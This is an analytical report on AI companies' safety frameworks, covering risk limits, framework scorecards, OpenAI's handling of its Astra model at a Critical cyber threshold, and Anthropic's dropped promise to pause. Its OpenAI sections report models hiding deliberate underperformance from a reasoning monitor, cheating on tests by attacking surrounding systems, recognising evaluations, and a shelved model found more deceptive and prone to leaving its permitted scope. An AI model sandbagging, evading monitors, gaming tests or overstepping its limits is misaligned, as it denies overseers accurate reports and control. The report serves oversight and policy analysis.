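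Another argument for risk limits is that they take account of the world outside the model. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for often neglecting this, including how many people want to cause harm and what they are able to do. A model is more dangerous when a well-funded terrorist group is looking for a weapon, even if the model's capabilities haven't changed. Because capability thresholds are not tied to particular ways harm could happen, they also make it harder for a company to justify how strong its safeguards need to be.

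The main objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to support such a limit. Suppose analysts are 90% confident that a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in a million, but think there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the danger and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The average is:

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000101

This is just above a limit of 1 in 10,000, although the analysts' most likely figure is a hundred times below it. Nearly all of the average comes from the 10%, which is probably little more than a guess. If the analysts had said 5%, the model would have passed comfortably. A company that wanted to release the model could therefore get it under the limit without lying, just by feeling slightly more confident.

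Anthropic has already set a numerical requirement that it could not measure. Its first policy called for a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, but said that numerical predictions might become necessary in future.

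Numerical thresholds may not suit some harms. Ziosi and colleagues note that some researchers have proposed thresholds for harms such as discrimination, while others find it very difficult to express violations of people's rights in the terms of risk management.

Regulators can avoid choosing a number by comparing a new system with existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. This seems reasonable for trains, which have long accident records and improve slowly. For AI, the principle would allow a dangerous model whenever competitors' latest models were just as dangerous.

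The objection about uncertainty is strong against using a number as an automatic trigger, because a company's right to sell its product would then depend on a guess. It is weaker against stating a number at all, because people who call a risk "low" are making the same guess less openly. In the example above, a reviewer who sees the figure of 10% can ask where it came from and what would happen at 5% or 20%. A company that publishes an estimate should probably include such a range, since a single figure looks more reliable than it is.

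### Setting the risk limit first

Koessler and colleagues (2024) propose setting a risk limit first and deriving capability thresholds from it. This is meant to keep the benefits of numbers without requiring a new estimate of the risk of catastrophe for every decision. For example, suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack with biological weapons.

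1. Analysts estimate that 20 people a year would seriously try to use the model for an attack.
2. Safeguards stop 95% of them, which leaves an average of one attempt a year.
3. That attempt may therefore have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.
4. An attack has five stages, as in OpenAI's tests, and the attacker must complete them all. If the stages are independent and equally hard, a success rate of 16% at each gives about 1 in 10,000 (0.16^5 ≈ 0.0001).

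The capability threshold is then 16%. If novices using the model complete a typical stage more often than that, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model. Testers can measure the novices' success rate with harmless substitute tasks, and the company does not have to re-estimate the probability of an attack for every model.

The calculation also shows which assumptions matter. Without any safeguards, all 20 attempts would go ahead and the threshold would fall to about 9%. If 200 people a year tried instead of 20, the right threshold with safeguards would be 10%, so a tenfold error in this very uncertain estimate moves the threshold by only 6 percentage points. Errors in the test are more serious, because a true success rate of 20% at each stage instead of 16% would triple the risk. It is also optimistic to assume that the stages are independent, because someone who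 completes the early stages is probably more skilled than average and more likely to complete the rest.

This method lets the parts of the definition differ in detail. The risk limit can be a single figure that rarely changes. The capability threshold can be precise but open to revision when better tests appear or attackers change their methods. Anyone who revises it has to show that the risk stays within the limit. A change like the one from version 3.1 to 3.4 of Anthropic's policy would then come with a calculation that outsiders could dispute.

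A detailed definition probably works better for some dangers than for others. For weapons and cyberattacks, analysts can at least describe the attackers, stages and victims, and Ziosi and colleagues point to recent proposals for basing capability thresholds on such scenarios. For automated AI research, nobody has a convincing way to get from a doubling of progress to a yearly probability of catastrophe, so any number would be mostly made up. A general standard may be the best definition available for now, which makes the choice of who applies it more important.

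## How well do company frameworks define their limits?

Most company frameworks define unacceptable risk too vaguely for outsiders to predict what the company will do or to check whether it kept its word. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, reached this conclusion in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the main study of the question. They scored twelve frameworks. Anthropic's got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere's the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

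### How the graders awarded marks

The graders drew 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, setting limits on them, reducing them, and governing the people who decide. Companies scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with 0% if the framework did not mention the matter, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderate one. One researcher marked the first three headings, another marked the fourth, and two more then checked all the marks for consistency. The graders published their reasons for all 780 marks (65 for each of 12 companies), so anyone can dispute a particular one.

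The graders gave higher marks for firm promises than for optional ones. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, the text had changed to "we may notify", and xAI's mark fell. Google also lost marks when its framework became less specific. The older version gave an example of AI crossing a threshold by speeding up research to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The newer one referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The graders found no clear justification for these changes, though they accept that the companies' practice may have stayed the same.

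### Why companies scored so badly on risk tolerance

The risk tolerance criteria measure whether a company has stated the most risk it will accept. Nearly every company scored below 10%. The exceptions were Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%).

Several companies did reasonably well at describing the harm. Meta got 75% on that criterion for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI got 50% for specifying more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

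No company stated what probability of a given harm it would accept. OpenAI quantifies severe harm, but the graders gave it 10% on this criterion, objecting that "it is unclear what probability of severe harm they would accept."

Companies also said almost nothing about how they chose their limits. Nearly all of them scored 0% for seeking outside advice or public input. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a rule that attempts to trick the model must succeed less than 1% of the time.

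To see how much better companies could do, the graders combined the best marks that any company got on each criterion into one imaginary framework. It would score 54% overall, with 75% for governance but only 39% for setting limits. The graders suggest that AI companies could copy board committees and risk officers from other industries today, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A lack of methods would excuse some of the low marks but not the missing probabilities, because a company can say how much risk it would accept before it can measure that risk.

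### How much do the weights matter?

The ranking depends partly on how much weight the graders gave each criterion. If governance did not count and the other three headings counted equally, OpenAI would lead with about 33% and Anthropic would fall to about 29%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, would drop from third place to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

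Different weights would not bring any company's overall score to 50%, though, because none reached 50% under any of the four headings. The choice of benchmark matters more. The graders call it aspirational, since nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop these practices. A score of 18% therefore means that a framework contains little of what people would expect from a mature dangerous industry, not that the company is 18% safe.

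### A second set of grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Five of the companies also appear in SaferAI's study.

| Company | SaferAI: whole framework | SaferAI: setting limits | Index: safety framework | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B− | C+ |
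| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D | F |

Both put Anthropic and OpenAI first, and in its index the institute also asks the leading companies for measurable thresholds. The institute based its framework grades on SaferAI's indicators and used some of SaferAI's evidence, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent assessments would provide. However, the institute's reviewers did their own grading and had newer documents. SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, by which time Anthropic had dropped that promise.

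Reviewers for the index could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked. This lets experts focus on what they think matters most, but it makes some grades hard to explain. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D− for safety frameworks although neither has published one, and the institute attributes those grades largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek, another Chinese company with no published framework, got an F.

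Some of the indicators measure agreement with a particular view of AI. In the information sharing category, a company scores higher if it answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could oppose that ban and still be careful with its models.

The Future of Life Institute reports that the panel's harshest criticism concerned promises to pause, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

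The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts the growth in company frameworks as progress. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, although most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary. The report also finds that pre-release testing has become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A framework with a precise threshold and a strict response would score well with anyone grading it, but it would still fail if the tests missed the dangerous ability.

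### Can a company score well and behave badly?

SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks, and they acknowledge that a company might do more or less than it writes down. They also gave marks for making a promise regardless of its quality, so a company could earn marks for a clear capability threshold that it had set far too high.

xAI shows how far a mark and behaviour can differ. It got 75% for its commitment to tell the public about its risk assessments, one of the highest marks on that criterion. Yet in July 2025 it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, although its framework promised to share such results.

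Companies with weaker models can easily make ambitious promises, because they are unlikely to reach the thresholds soon. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as leaders. The leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, or the smaller companies may not yet have had to act on their promises.

The graders defend their method by arguing that companies ought to publish these practices, so a thin framework is a failing in itself. This seems right if frameworks are meant to let outsiders hold companies to account. The scores are much less useful for predicting which company will cause a disaster.

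### Do companies keep their written promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the public behaviour of 16 companies with an earlier set of eight pledges from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting models against theft was only 17%, but companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so this low score may reflect limited disclosure more than weak security.

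*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six companies that had not published the framework they promised at the Seoul summit: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish one.

Leading companies have also released models without the test results that outsiders expected:

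- **Google** opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. It told reporters that the model was not a frontier model and would not get one.
- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. An adviser said soon after the release that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results.

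Two of these explanations depend on words that the companies define for themselves. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but it also decides which deployments are major. Someone who thinks GPT-4.1 was a major deployment will conclude that OpenAI broke its promise, and OpenAI can reply that the promise never applied. The vague wording that SaferAI marked down allows this kind of dispute.

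xAI's case raises a further problem. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability were above them. The final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer included those thresholds. A draft binds nobody, and xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but it gave outsiders no way to tell.

California can now penalise a large developer for violating its own framework, but the SaferAI researchers consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

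### What can outside auditors see?

Only an outsider with access to a company can find out whether its practice matches its framework, and few frameworks provide for outside review. G42 promised yearly external audits. The version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI graded promised a review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could report that Anthropic had followed its procedure, but not that the procedure had led to a bad decision. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

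Outside evaluators' access improved in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. METR, for example, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports using confidential evidence. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

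In November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the assessors' announcements and from documents that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
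| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; may not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

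Under an agreement with OpenAI, Transluce's staff work on OpenAI's premises with a handful of models, including at least one that the public can't use, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand, decides on any request for more access, and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

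Critics also complained about the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

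The restrictions matter because an assessor who sees only what the company selects can miss whatever the company has overlooked. Talking to staff is one of the best ways to discover such oversights. Still, OpenAI admitted these organisations voluntarily, and Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, though he says it falls short of Altman's pledge. The contracts also go further than OpenAI's framework by barring OpenAI from asking Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and by letting Apollo explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions. A rating based on the framework alone would not account for these protections.

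The four assignments, as announced, cover how models behave in training and inside the company, and how well OpenAI would detect misbehaviour. None includes checking whether OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in the right place or follows its framework when it releases a model. Apollo's four-month assignment runs into 2027, so most of what these assessors learn will come too late to affect decisions OpenAI made in 2026.

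## Did OpenAI's thresholds change what it did with Astra?

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks changed how the company developed and released Astra, but did not stop its development or release. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed some of its work on the model and tightened security around it. A July security incident involving unreleased OpenAI models caused part of the slowdown. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its strongest hacking functions restricted, less than four weeks after first warning that the model might reach the Critical threshold.

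### From warning to release

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) wrote that this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

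On 18 August, OpenAI reported wider delays. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. Customers got the model two days later.

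### What the framework required

The version of the framework in force dated from April 2025. The table compares what OpenAI wrote in it about Critical models with what the company did.

| Requirement or expectation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and continued the rest |
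| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring, but had not yet moved all the work to secure systems by 18 August |
| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Judged on 1 September that it had them |
| The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide | Followed this procedure |
| Publish test results and the reasons for a major release | Published a long system card on the day of release |
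| Update the framework before any model becomes Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Did not update it |

The first requirement is the hardest to judge. The framework calls for a halt, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported only that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the duty to halt began.

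If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities, OpenAI had to stop until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the controls it listed that day were the standard, because the framework requires it only to specify the safeguards before continuing. But the list was general, with items such as "restricted network and tool access", and the framework does not define what a Critical standard must contain, so outsiders can't check that reply.

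If the duty began only when OpenAI formally declared that Astra had met the threshold, it never had any effect, because by then OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient. The framework partly supports the earlier date, since it requires extra safeguards during development even for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so releasing one did not in itself break its rules. The 2023 version was stricter as written. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". That version scored risk after safeguards, so Astra might still have passed, but OpenAI would have had to argue that safeguards reduced the model's risk to medium or lower. OpenAI did not cite its clause about less careful competitors to justify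 the release.

### Was Astra really Critical?

OpenAI had to use judgement to decide that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found two more that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

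The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked it to attack the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

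Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware (38%), while OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%). But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many", and cited Irregular's results. To its credit, OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. That choice was probably easier than it would have been under a stricter policy, since OpenAI announced the label and its approval of the safeguards on the same day.

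### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI published a lot about Astra's safeguards, but when it announced its verdict, it did not say what result would have been too weak for release. In one set of tests, attackers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse would still have had to get past separate filters and account monitoring.

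OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, but this safeguard had become weaker because Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra before release, but did not complete its tests of how easily the model could evade monitoring while carrying out tasks.

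OpenAI's defence is that these results came from telling the model to misbehave. Without such instructions, Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence about Astra's tendencies, though a few days after the release OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

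### Which actions followed from the threshold?

Press reports gave different causes for the slowdown, partly because they described different pauses. Axios attributed the measures of 7 August to the framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the training pauses that OpenAI reported on 18 August to the July incident. OpenAI's statements mostly support both accounts.

| Action | Main cause, according to OpenAI |
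|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The incident |
| Holding back the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new controls | The threshold |
| Monitoring all Astra use that involves tools, not only training and tests | The threshold |
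| Encrypting Astra's files and restricting access to them | The threshold |
| Limiting customers' access to advanced hacking functions | The threshold |

The second and third rows are the least certain. On 18 August, OpenAI mentioned the incident and Astra's test results together before describing the two-week pause. On 1 September, it wrote that the pause had come "after" the incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure. For the largest run, it cited the need for higher safety and security standards, which both events had made more urgent.

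Even the last four rows may overstate the threshold's effect. OpenAI had strengthened its protections against hacking with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as High for cyberattacks. It had also just learned from the incident that its research systems were not secure enough. Even without the threshold, it would probably have tightened security around a model that was much better at hacking. The best evidence that the threshold had some effect is the timing of the extra monitoring. OpenAI already required it for training and tests, and extended it to all Astra work with tools after concluding that the model might be Critical.

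### What did the slowdown cost?

OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and described some of the delays, but gave no total. Reinforcement learning on some models stopped for two weeks. The largest run was on hold from at least 18 to 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. The extra monitoring also uses computing power.

The delay to Astra's release is harder to measure. OpenAI said it had delayed "parts of" the model's development and release, but never gave the original release date. The 27 days between the first warning and the release can't all be counted as delay, because some of that time would have gone on ordinary testing and Astra might not have been ready much sooner.

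Customers also faced limits. At launch, they could use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but not to create working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the advanced functions and planned to extend it later to trusted users who defend computer systems. This delayed access for the people who would gain most from a model that finds unknown flaws, because they could repair the flaws before criminals used them.

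Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also wrongly flag legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user might then have to review the action before Astra continued. For businesses that connect their own software to the model, the task would stop.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

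OpenAI made a bigger commercial sacrifice a few weeks later, though apparently no capability threshold was involved. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

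OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which examined whether it stayed within its permitted scope and how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

The framework's thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas these evaluations measure what it tends to do, so no level of dishonesty makes a model High or Critical. But the framework could have mattered indirectly. If a model is High or Critical in any category, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against the model itself causing harm. For example, it can argue that the model shows very few signs of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably at least as good at hacking as Astra, so this requirement probably applied to it too, and poor results on honesty would have made that argument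 much harder.

Jain reportedly explained that the model fell short of company standards. Those standards may include a written pass mark, since OpenAI said on 1 September that it had strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds". If so, the public does not know what it is.

The less formal standard therefore had the stronger effect, since it led OpenAI to cancel a launch, while the published threshold led only to a delay and some restrictions. This suggests that OpenAI's willingness to hold back a product does not depend on its framework. Because the standard is unpublished, the company could also lower it without anyone noticing. If OpenAI released a later model that did equally badly, outsiders could not cite a rule it had broken. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one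 to make it.

The cancellation did not hold up the whole 6.1 series. OpenAI published safety information for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

### Has OpenAI published the new framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have published its revised framework by early December 2026. Its *Safety* news page listed no new version among the publications from 7 October to 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, explains OpenAI's current safeguards in three stages: research, internal use and release to customers.

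Press reports described the revision more dramatically than OpenAI did. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was "rewriting the whole thing". OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. The revision could keep, move or replace the Critical threshold.

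The most likely change is more detail about training. The 2025 version did not specify safeguards for developing a Critical model, and OpenAI has since had to invent some. For example, it now tests how Astra models behave before staff can use them as coding agents, and it does not put models that fail into use. If the new framework includes such rules, it will partly describe what the company already does. Including them would still be useful, because outsiders could then see whether OpenAI had dropped a rule.

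### A real constraint or a formality?

The main argument that the threshold worked is that OpenAI acted quickly. The company announced the problem within a day of reaching its conclusion, before it was sure, and paused work that its researchers presumably wanted to continue. A definition from 2025 gave staff an agreed reason to stop. Without it, they would have had to persuade their colleagues during a busy week that these test results were worse than the last ones. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution".

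The opposing argument is that OpenAI sold a model beyond the threshold 27 days after the first warning, even though the threshold was supposed to mark a new kind of danger. During that time the company designed, built, tested and approved its safeguards. It also announced that the framework needed revising. Outside organisations tested the model, but OpenAI's leaders made the final decision, and they were unlikely to find that the company had failed a standard they were still writing.

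The safeguards may have been adequate despite the speed, since a large company can do a lot in four weeks and OpenAI had been building similar protections for months. The more serious problem is that outsiders can't tell whether a standard is demanding or convenient when the company writes it after the model has arrived. On the public evidence, the threshold probably affected how carefully OpenAI handled Astra and perhaps when it released the model, but there is little sign that it could have led OpenAI to withhold it.

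The 2025 framework also does not specify Critical safeguards for biological weapons or AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated Astra High for biological weapons, and the model stayed below the warning level on all four of the newer tests for Critical abilities. The company has begun to prepare for a model that reaches that level. It is developing four attack scenarios, held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, and is drawing up a list of possible safeguards. If OpenAI publishes a Critical standard before a model reaches Critical, outsiders will be able to check whether the company halts when it should.

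## Did Anthropic's thresholds change what it released?

Anthropic's written thresholds clearly changed the terms of one release, Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In February 2026, the company dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It later restricted access to one model and delayed the training of another, but its safety policy required neither step.

### May 2025: stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

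Under the policy Anthropic had in May 2025, it could release a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Before releasing a model that had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to add safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and confirm that the model did not need stronger ones.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. They could not make that case for a model that might have crossed a threshold, so doubt alone was enough to require the safeguards.

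Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon, although nobody had shown that it would. The company released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards. On the same day it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them.

Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. They included four kinds of protection against misuse:

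- access controls, with looser restrictions only for users whom Anthropic had vetted;
- classifiers that check requests and answers as they appear;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- a procedure for quickly blocking new jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards.

ASL-3 also required better protection of the model's files against theft, but Anthropic narrowed this requirement on 14 May, eight days before the release. The requirement had explicitly excluded only threats from insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. After the change, it excluded threats from any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

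Anthropic said the danger from biological weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. It added that few employees could steal the model's files. The second point seems weak, because a single thief could give everyone an unguarded copy by posting the files online. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak was more likely. But because Anthropic changed the standard just before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the old one.

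Without the threshold, Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 at about the same time with weaker filters. Strong filters block some legitimate questions about biology, so a company has a reason to wait for firm evidence of danger before adding them. Anthropic would have waited a long time, since it still had no compelling evidence more than nine months later. The policy also gave engineers a specific set of safeguards to build before the next big model was ready. Anthropic still counts this kind of pressure as one of the policy's past successes.

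### February 2026: Anthropic drops the promise to pause

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer included the commitment.

The promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to regulate the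 danger.

Anthropic dropped the promise mainly because competitors would continue while it paused. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also wanted to relieve the pressure on staff to find that models were below the thresholds.

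The table shows the main changes that Williams and Freund describe.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Implied promise to pause | No promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and may fall if competitors do less | Start lower, and rise if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
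| How far ahead Anthropic specifies safeguards | Two levels beyond current abilities | One level |
| If a competitor has better safeguards | No commitment to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |
| New public documents | | Risk reports and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. But it doesn't promise to delay a model while it tries to match a competitor's better safeguards, and it describes its safety goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

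Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Anthropic can reply that it had always been free to revise the policy and that anyone could read the exception. But many readers thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them, so this reply defends the policy's wording better than the impression it gave. Anthropic also didn't rely on the exception when it dropped the promise. It was preparing for a situation that, by its own account, had not yet arisen.

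Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options:

- keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind its competitors;
- keep the promise but use the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk;
- drop the promise openly and add other protections.

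They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they see a loss, because a pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning that might have moved governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while still selling the model would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open in return.

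Anthropic could have promised more without committing to a pause. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. Neither would put the company far behind its competitors, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

The change did not lead Anthropic to release any model it was holding back at the time. Two weeks earlier, the company had decided that its Opus 4.6 model was below the next threshold for automated research, so it did not have to pause. Dropping the promise would matter only if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

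### Risk reports instead of fixed limits

A company that sets a fixed limit decides beforehand what it will do if a model crosses that limit. In a risk report, Anthropic instead argues that the risk is low or worth taking. Its leaders then decide what to do, so a bad result has no automatic consequence.

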